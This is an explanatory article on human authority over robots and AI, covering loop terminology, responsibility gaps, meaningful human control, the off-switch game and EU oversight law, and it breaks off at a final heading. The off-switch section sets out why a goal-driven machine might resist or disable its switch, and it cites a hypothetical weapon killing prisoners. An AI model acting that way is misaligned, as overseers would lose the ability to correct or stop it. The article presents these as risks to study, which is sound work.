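# Human authority over robots and AI, and the bodies proposed to secure it

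## What does it mean for a human to have the final say over a machine?

Human authority over robots and artificial intelligence (AI) is the principle that people should have the final say over what automated systems do. Having the final say means holding the recognised power to make, refuse, reverse or stop a decision, whatever the machine recommends. Versions of this principle appear in codes of robot ethics, data protection law, military policy and recent bills on advanced AI. It matters most for autonomous systems, the robots and programs that select and carry out actions without a person approving each one. It is less clear what the person must be able to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who propose human oversight as a safeguard typically do not specify what it involves.

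### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a program to score loan applications, and the program recommends refusing one. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, lists credit approval among consequential automated decisions.

Suppose a program decides to refuse a loan. With a human in the loop, a loan officer must approve the refusal before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the program sends out the refusal while the officer watches outgoing decisions on a screen and can hold one back. With a human over the loop, a credit committee sets the cut-off score and the limits on the program's use, and reviews refusal rates across all applicants once a month, but nobody reviews individual applications.

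When the officer goes to lunch, the application waits for her if she is in the loop, but the refusal goes out if she is on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without her contribution, and on the loop if it produces outputs by default but she can prevent, change or override them. It compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Older schemes rank automation by degree, which obscures this difference. On a well-known scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Although the levels are adjacent, if the officer does nothing, the computer acts only at level 6.

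What a reviewer can change also depends on when the review happens. An officer who reads a program's refusals before the letters go out can still help those applicants, but reading them a month later can only change how the program treats future ones. Baum and Laux count after-the-fact review, and limits that people set in advance, as further forms of being on the loop. A separate term, "over the loop", is more useful for both because neither gives anyone a say in an individual case.

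The meanings of "in the loop", "on the loop" and similar terms vary, so readers of a law or company policy need to check its definitions. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). *Human Agency and Oversight*, a web guide that reproduces EU definitions from 2019, extends "on the loop" to intervention during the system's design. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, sorts robotic weapons by whether humans are in, on or out of the loop, but counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervisor's role is so limited that he is effectively absent.

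One machine can also combine several arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. For braking, people can only set the sensitivity beforehand. Saying that a car or a bank "has a human in the loop" therefore means little without specifying which decision the human is in the loop for.

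To decide how much human involvement a decision needs, PDPC suggests weighing the probability and severity of harm, along with whether a person could feasibly take part. Its example of minimal involvement is Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. No person could review them all, and a poor match rarely hurts anyone, so Grab leaves humans out of the individual decisions. A wrongly refused mortgage is more serious, and a bank has more time to decide. In practice, organisations seem to be moving away from case-by-case approval. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found near-universal agreement that the human in the loop is the current default, but many interviewees expected a shift to the human on the loop. One of them, from the energy industry, described building up confidence in a system and then seeing how to "incrementally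 release the human". These are expectations, not measurements of what companies have done.

Some researchers would drop the vocabulary of "the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that it is appealing as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the simplification does harm. In early work on remotely operated machines the loop was real, because information ran from sensors to a controller and instructions ran back to the motors. A credit decision has no such return path. Worse, keeping a colleague "in the loop" ordinarily means keeping her informed without expecting her to act, so a bank can truthfully say its officer is in the loop when she only receives copies. This objection is fair against loose use of the term, but it has less force against Baum and Laux's definition, since receiving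 copies is neither a gate nor a switch.

It can also be unclear what the person is there to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to separate traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses are used as training data. The loan officer might be doing any of these, but only authorising or blocking the refusal gives her a say in what happens to the applicant.

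### Four powers

We can know what role, if any, the officer has in one refusal without knowing who may switch the program off or who allowed the bank to use it. People who speak generally of "human control" tend to conflate four powers that different people usually hold.

| Power | In the loan case | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| To decide a case | Grant or refuse this application | The operator, here the loan officer |
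| To override an output | Replace the program's refusal with a loan | The officer, her supervisor or the bank's complaints unit |
| To stop a system | Suspend the program for every applicant | The bank's management, or a regulator with a shutdown power |
| To decide whether a system is built or used at all | Commission, permit or ban the program | The bank or its supplier, a licensing body, the legislature |

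Deciding a case and overriding a machine's decision are different tasks, even though both can lead to the same outcome for the applicant. An officer who overrides starts from the machine's answer rather than from the file, and needs a reason to depart from that answer, whereas agreeing with it does not require the same explanation. EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system's recommendation later turns out to have been correct.

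Overriding single decisions is also a poor substitute for stopping the program. If it misreads the income of every self-employed applicant, the officer can correct only the refusals she notices, one at a time, so somebody has to suspend or retrain it. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among three roles. Real-time overseers halt or correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch aggregate performance and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, these might be a radiologist, a system designer and a compliance officer. PDPC adds that if a person cannot take over a safety-critical system, someone should at least be able to shut it down safely.

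The decision to build or use a system at all comes before any of this, and the public sees least of it. The EU definitions of 2019 include this decision under "human in command", the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) takes the phrase to mean ultimate authority over the system, even where the system acts autonomously. Inside a company, this power may be held at a fairly low level. PDPC recommends that each model have an "owner" in some department who decides which models go into service. Legislatures and treaty conferences can take the choice away from companies and armies. Human Rights Watch asked for this when it called on states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

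A guarantee of one of these powers may not include the others. For example, a bank can truthfully promise that an officer may override any refusal by its program, even if no public body in the country could make the bank switch the program off.

### Authority, control and responsibility

Even a person who clearly holds one of these powers may be unable to use it. Authority is the right to decide, control is the ability to put the decision into effect, and responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. Automation separates the three, though in a well-run office the same person has them all, which is perhaps why people seldom distinguish them.

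Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had undisputed authority to fly the aircraft but could not always control it. According to the EDPS, Boeing assumed that software called MCAS would handle routine stabiliser adjustments while pilots dealt with anything subtler. The software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots, who had inadequate training and little information from Boeing about the system, hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing people on board.

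People can lose control of a machine even when nothing physically prevents them from overriding it. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a program called HART to forecast whether suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but EDPS reports that they frequently followed the program's recommendation. It calls this a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Frequent agreement alone does not prove automation bias, because an officer who agrees with a sound forecast for her own reasons is still making the decision herself. Proof would require evidence of what officers did when the forecast was bad.

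In other cases the people best placed to object have no authority. When the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The reverse also happens. An engineer at the bank's software supplier may be able to change the cut-off score in an afternoon, although nobody gave her the right to decide who gets credit.

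Researchers worry most about arrangements that make humans answerable for harm but give them no means to prevent it, a danger Gaube and colleagues warn about. For example, a bank officer who must sign several hundred refusals a day is formally in the loop, and if a refusal proves unlawful, the bank can point to her signature. Wilson and colleagues take up researcher Ben Green's warning that oversight policies can let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then shirk accountability for the damage.

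Gaube and colleagues hold that an overseer needs two things to have control: the understanding to see that she should act, and the causal influence to do so. Some philosophers go further and require meaningful human control, which means that a person's reasons must shape what the system does, so that someone can answer for it.

### From Asimov's laws to rules for people

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first rule; and it must protect itself as long as doing so conflicts with neither of the other two. These rules place duties only on the robot, not on the people who build, sell and deploy it.

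In 2009, Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of robotics that shifted part of the responsibility from robots to humans. According to Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019), the first law forbids humans from deploying a robot unless the humans and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The other two laws still apply to the robot.

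A group of academics, engineers and others drafted the British principles of robotics in September 2010, at a retreat organised by two public research funders, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). The group had practical objections to Asimov's laws: a robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what instructions mean. Its main objection was that the laws treat robots as if they were people, when any law should apply to the humans who design and use them. The second principle begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The fifth requires that it be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues suggested a licence and register for robots, similar to the British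 state's register of who is responsible for each car. They thought this a better model than the one for dogs and cats, whose owners do not have to register.

*The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) explains that the group meant the first three principles to correct Asimov's three laws. A robot is not a responsible party, so it cannot be forbidden to kill, but people can refrain from designing robots as tools for killing. The group accepted an exception for national security. It also replaced obedience, which presupposes a moral agent, with a duty to comply with existing law, and self-protection, which presupposes a self, with product safety. Bryson says the motive was that many people are eager to see something of themselves in machines, which leaves room for companies and governments to escape blame by setting up robots as the responsible party.

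The principles are not law, and Boden and colleagues did not offer them as law. They make people responsible for robots but barely address people's authority over them. A robot could act all day with nobody watching and still satisfy the fifth principle, as long as a person was registered as responsible for it.

Under the human control principle, one of the 23 Asilomar principles of January 2017 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI, humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in pursuit of objectives that humans have chosen. Conn (2017) discusses this principle with several researchers in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*. The principle gives people the power to decide whether a machine is used, and it allows them to hand over any number of individual cases.

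Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist whom Conn interviewed, doubted that anyone could tell when a system had broken the principle, because people make AI and so have in some sense delegated whatever it decides. He took the rule to require conscious delegation. The controller of a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but has decided to leave that to the machine. Greene saw that this reading works for footsteps but not for a machine that behaves in an open-ended way. Someone who asks an assistant to solve a problem does not add that he must not commit murder or spend all the company's money on it; she relies on assumptions that she has never spelled out. With a flexible enough machine, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" The bank's committee faces a small version of this problem. It chose to delegate the scoring of applicants, but it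 is much harder to say whether it also chose every pattern of refusal that the program later produced.

### What a regulator can do

No one enforces either list of principles. Enforcement is usually the job of a regulator, a public body to which the legislature gives some or all of six functions.

- To advise is to publish guidance that nobody is obliged to follow.
- To set standards is to write down what a system must achieve, such as a maximum rate of wrongful refusals.
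- To license is to forbid the bank to use the program until the regulator has approved it.
- To inspect is to demand the bank's records and test the program.
- To punish is to impose a fine or other penalty for a breach that has already happened.
- To stop is to order the bank to suspend the program while it is still running.

Regulators often begin with advice because it is quick to issue. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published an expressly non-binding guide to human oversight, pending formal European standards. In January 2026, Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. By May, Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, had asked the government what would trigger a change from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), began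 its reply by describing the framework as guidance.

A British group called Women Leading in AI asked for much more in February 2019. According to Robohub's summary, it recommended a regulatory approach modelled on the one for medicines, and a public body to audit algorithms, investigate individuals' complaints, spread good practice and issue notices and fines. Companies could earn a "Certificate of Fairness" that would reduce their liability. It is unclear from the summary whether the body could have used its notices to order a company to switch off a system.

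## Why should humans keep the final say, and when is that a mistake?

The power to overrule or switch off a machine is worth having only if a person's judgement is sometimes better than the machine's. Four arguments for keeping that power recur in the literature. Someone must be answerable when a machine does harm. People affected by a serious decision deserve a decision-maker who can weigh reasons. Those who exercise public power need a mandate from the public. And a person with a veto can correct errors in a machine's goals. None of these arguments shows that a person should approve every decision, and the last one implies that a person with poor judgement should sometimes not use the veto.

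### Someone has to answer for the harm

Whoever controls an ordinary machine is usually responsible for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this rule with a candle. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual, written or implicit, lets the owner know what to expect from a device and so transfers control and responsibility to her.

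Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this rule. In one example, Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, the robot dog Sony began selling in 1999. It adjusts its own gait, finds that galloping saves battery power, gallops around a flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. The programmers could not have prevented all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias calls it a responsibility gap when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

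Matthias thought that in a growning number of cases, a person could not approve everything a machine does. A program that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building handles too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas is useful because no senior pathologist is available there, so requiring one to check its results would defeat its purpose. He also thought society would not give up these machines, and that morality and law would have to adapt instead.

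The argument for a human final say therefore also needs the premise that people should not hand over a decision if nobody could answer for the result. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) defends this premise for war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He then considers whom a court could fairly try.

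- The programmers may have warned the army of the system's limits. In any case, an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does when a shell may land off target. But a shell does not select its target, and the more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
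- The machine cannot answer for the deaths, because punishment requires someone who can suffer, in a way that could move others to sympathy or remorse.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to be responsible for what they do. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical.

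Sparrow's conclusion depends heavily on what "autonomous" means. He grants that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the comparison with artillery may be close enough, and the officer remains responsible. The gap in responsibility opens only when the machine chooses its targets in some stronger sense, which he admits is somewhat mysterious. Other philosophers reject his conclusion even on his own moral assumptions. *Just War and Robots' Killings* accepts that saving more lives overall does not settle whether robots may kill, but still defends the view that they may.

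People also already live with some responsibility gaps. Matthias observes that if a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the loss, as it does with other accidents, through taxes and insurance. This seems adequate for a lost rover, but it is less adequate for a wrongful killing, where, as Sparrow says, the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were.

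### Tracking and tracing

Including a person in the process does not close the gap if she can only press a button when a light comes on. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. The phrase still has no agreed definition. The most developed philosophical account is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. The paper counts machines as part of that process and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

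Tracking means that the whole system, including its operators and software, responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system's behaviour would have changed to match if those reasons or facts had been different. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies failed a test of this kind. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

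Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who properly understood it. She must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects.

Matthias's robot dog fails both conditions. Its gallop responds to battery life but would not respond to a room full of children, although not hurting a child matters far more to the parents and the designers. For tracing, suppose the engineers know that the robot can develop new gaits but assume that parents will supervise it, while the parents accept responsibility for what happens at home but believe the toy only walks. Then nobody both understands the robot and feels answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it,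 and conclude that such a weapon is outside meaningful human control even if nobody intends to misuse it.

The manufacturer could fix the robot by making it slow down near children. The parents could instead keep it in a fenced area, as a city could give self-driving cars their own lanes to keep them away from cyclists. Someone also has to teach buyers what the robot may learn to do and what responsibility they are taking on, to satisfy tracing. After these changes, the robot could be under meaningful human control even though nobody approves its steps.

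This offers a partial answer to Matthias. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car at the moment of the crash, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink. Similarly, if a company knowingly sells a robot whose learning it cannot predict for use around children, its responsibility traces back to that decision. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without advertising the dangers. The responsibility gap then shrinks to cases in which everyone took proper care and disclosed the risks.

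The account's weakness is that much depends on how people interpret "relevant" and "sufficient". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people with different values may disagree about whether a system satisfies tracking. They suggest that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules set by public authority and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's eccentric reading of them. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, uses tracking as the basis for more specific design requirements for cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot.

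### A decision-maker who can weigh reasons

Answerability matters when a decision goes wrong, but some philosophers think a person can also have a complaint about a machine's decision that was correct. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that where life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision, even if human experts agree that the machine got it right. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the philosopher John Tasioulas says it is a "massive" if that AI would produce better outcomes at all. Even if it did, he asks whether it could justify and answer for its decisions, and whether they would show the reciprocity and solidarity possible when one human judges another.

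An abstract for an Oxford lecture, listed by OxTalks, distinguishes human dignity from the wish to be judged by an agent who can grasp and explain moral reasons. A machine that really grasped moral reasons would satisfy that wish, but a defender of dignity could still object that no human had made the decision.

A human may sign a decision without having done the reasoning behind it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Under the plan, an AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim and gives its analysis. A human referee who agrees signs the decision. If the referee disagrees, they revise the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy. The claimant receives reasons under the referee's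 name, though the AI may have produced them.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) makes the fullest case against a general right to have a human decide. Huq, a law professor at Chicago, tests four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the machine's reasoning about the individual's case, and wider social effects. He finds that none justifies the right in general. He also points out that people are involved in machine decisions too, because they design the system, so the dispute is about when a human takes part. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality.

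Huq would not use machines for decisions that require moral judgement, or where nothing measurable can stand in for what matters, such as when there is no good measure of job performance. This brings him closer to his opponents than his conclusion suggests. They still disagree about cases such as bail. Huq counts predictions about bail and sentencing among the tasks that machines can feasibly do, because courts make many such decisions and hold plenty of past data. The amount of data is irrelevant to anyone who thinks that a moral agent must be responsible for decisions about liberty.

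His own examples support both sides of the argument. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she lost federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case strongly supports giving people access to a human. But the error was factual, and a better background check would also have prevented it.

### Who gave the machine its power?

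According to the argument from mandate, people with recognised authority should decide how power that belongs to the public is used. A benefits office uses such power when it refuses a claim. Its officials hold that power under laws that a legislature passed, and they can lose their posts for abusing it, whereas a program has no post to lose. The argument has less force against a bank, which lends its own money, though it still applies to the rules that the bank must follow.

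Human authority also covers the values that engineers build into machines. Liu and Xu say that society should agree on a self-driving car's priorities in a crash, such as whether to protect its passengers or pedestrians first, rather than leave them to programmers alone. Agreement is difficult because, as they acknowledge, people from different cultures have different preferences about these dilemmas.

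Following a public mandate can lead to worse results, as it did in Flint, Michigan. Huq reports that in 2018, under pressure from the community, the city dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which was far less successful. Residents and their city government were surely entitled to make that choice, but that did not make it a good one. The argument from mandate supports the public's power to permit or withdraw a system, and like the Asilomar principle it allows people to delegate whole classes of decisions.

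### How much is a veto worth?

The fourth argument can be put in numbers. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

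The game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what she values. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a household robot could throw out a pile of papers. Doing so is worth +10 to the owner if the papers are rubbish and −20 if they are her tax records. The robot estimates a 0.6 probability that they are rubbish and 0.4 that they are tax records. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the owner to decide, and she never errs, she will let it throw out rubbish but stop it from throwing out tax records, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

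Now suppose the robot is 90% sure that the papers are rubbish. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But suppose the owner errs 20% of the time, whether or not the papers are rubbish. She allows 80% of the good disposals and 20% of the bad ones, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, slightly less than the 7 from acting without her.

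| The robot's choice | 60% sure the act is good | 90% sure the act is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 9 |
| Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 6.8 |

At the higher confidence level, the owner's veto saves 1.6 on average by stopping bad disposals and loses 1.8 by stopping good ones. Waiting for her is worthwhile only if she errs less than about 18% of the time. When the robot is just 60% sure, her veto is worth having even if she errs up to about 43% of the time.

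Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a person who never errs. Deferring to that person is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. The advantage equals the expected gain from good outcomes or the expected loss from bad ones, whichever is smaller. In the household robot's first case, the expected gain is 6 and the expected loss is 8, so deferring gains 6 over switching off. In the second case, they are 9 and 2, so deferring gains 2 over acting.

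The advantage comes from what the robot learns. When a sensible person presses the switch, that is evidence that the act was bad. A switch that went off at random would provide no such evidence, so the robot would have no positive reason to preserve it. A robot that is certain what the person wants also has nothing to learn from her, and has a reason to defer only if she never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

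The result rests on strong assumptions. The robot must be aiming at the person's good, which many people doubt of advanced AI. It must also be uncertain about that good and do what it announced. The person must choose, at least roughly, according to the act's real value to her. The model covers only one decision, and her response is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. If the robot could learn about them elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch and learn more before deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a simple model of human error in which mistakes are most likely when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and human irrationality.

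Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. Making the robot too confident is more dangerous. It uses its own estimates to decide whether to wait for its owner's decision, so an overconfident robot will conclude that waiting is not worthwhile. People who cannot check a machine's confidence therefore have a good reason to keep a switch that the machine cannot disable.

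### When the human makes things worse

The same calculation applies to a bank or a hospital deciding whether to keep a human veto. If the machine is usually right and the reviewer is often wrong, the veto does harm. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* grants that humans, unlike a mechanical process, can respond to new arguments, but warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

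The force of this objection depends on what "better" means. A hiring program may accurately predict which applicants will stay for five years when the employer wanted people who would do good work. Its accuracy then matters little, and a person who notices the mismatch is correcting the goal. Tasioulas (2022) would object more broadly, since *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* criticises the habit of treating ethics as fulfilling human preferences as far as possible. Still, if the goal is sound, as it is in finding lead pipes, and the machine is plainly better at it, people who insist on human judgement should explain what benefit justifies the extra errors.

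A related complaint is that humans are biased. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue against the view that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They say this view overlooks the complexity of both human and machine decisions, and that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. This is a fair reply to the claim that machines should take over everywhere, but it doesn't remove the loan officer's prejudice. A biased program can harm everyone who applies, not just the applicants who reach her desk. But an auditor can measure the program's bias by running it on thousands of old files, which is much harder to do with the officer.

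People are also slow. AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy told Conn in 2017 that humans had in many ways already surrendered control, because nobody can respond quickly enough to events in algorithmic trading. Sparrow expected the same in air combat, where decisions may have to be made faster than a human can make them. An enemy can also jam the link between a weapon and its overseer. Sparrow argued that once one country can do without overseers, every other country has a powerful incentive to follow.

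The best reply is to exercise control earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of collision-avoidance systems in aircraft. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system, though she can override it. Her responsibility is largely to check beforehand, herself or through others, that the system will let her do what she ought to do. The level of risk alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a human should decide. Liu and Xu propose full autonomy for AI in low-risk tasks, supervision in moderate-risk ones and a human decision in high-risk ones, including the control of surgical robots. But avoiding a mid-air collision is also a high-risk task, and waiting for a human decision could cause the collision.

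Earlier control also has a drawback, because people then have to foresee the situations that matter. If they are told only to watch a system that works 99% of the time, they stop paying attention. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, described this to Conn as the most dangerous situation.

The last objection is that the people in control may have bad aims, which better design cannot fix. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons and its behaviour traces back to a person who understood it, but the attack is still a crime. They conclude that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good but not sufficient. The off-switch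 game has the same limitation. In that model, an act's value is only its value to the person at the switch, so a robot built on it would defer to someone with criminal aims as readily as to someone with good ones.

Human control at least leaves a commander who could stand trial in such a case. But it does not protect her victims beforehand unless someone else can refuse her the weapon or order her to stop. Of the four arguments, only the argument from mandate deals with this directly, because it requires the person in charge to get her power from others, who can limit it or take it away.

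## Which laws already require a human to decide?

People who control automated systems can neglect or abuse that control, so legislatures have begun to impose duties on them. Some laws forbid organisations to leave certain decisions to software. Others require only that someone be able to step in, or that the person affected be able to ask for a human. As of 7 October 2026, several of the best-known duties do not yet apply.

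### The right not to be judged by software alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. For example, a bank that relies on either ground to refuse loans by software must have a person intervene if an applicant asks.

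The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, said in guidelines it revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under these guidelines, having a bank officer sign each refusal is not enough to stop the decisions from being "solely" automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the program's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still falls under the article. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the EU's highest court has since read Article 22 at least as broadly.

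That ruling, in case C-634/21, came in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies the score to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, an applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would not have the information to give her one.

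The judgment makes an employee's final signature much less useful to a lender as a defence. If staff nearly always follow the score, the decision has in effect been made before the file reaches them. But the Court did not say how much reliance is too much, so a bank whose officers departed from the score in a fifth of cases would be harder to judge than one whose officers never did.

### What an overseer must be able to do

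The EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems as well as their use. Its human oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that these include systems for employment decisions, credit assessment, education and the administration of justice. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, wording as of 27 July 2026). Providers are the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name. They can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to take.

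Under Article 14(4), the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

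A bank's screen that showed only a credit score and a "confirm" button would not satisfy most of these points. The loan officer would have to know, for instance, if the program is unreliable for self-employed applicants. She would also need enough information to interpret the score, and she would have to be able to grant the loan despite a low score.

Article 14 does not require a human to decide each case. A program could send out refusals by itself and still comply, provided that someone could effectively oversee it and reverse its output. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. The Commission took a similar line in its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. According to Bauer, the draft states that adding a person who cannot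 in fact overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk class.

A regulator can check that the bank named an overseer and sent her on a course, but it can't tell much from these records about whether she could recognise a bad refusal and reverse it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that clear standards are lacking for when oversight is "effective" and when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough.

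A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in footage of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule's recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are probably among the main uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

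### The duties of the organisation that uses the system

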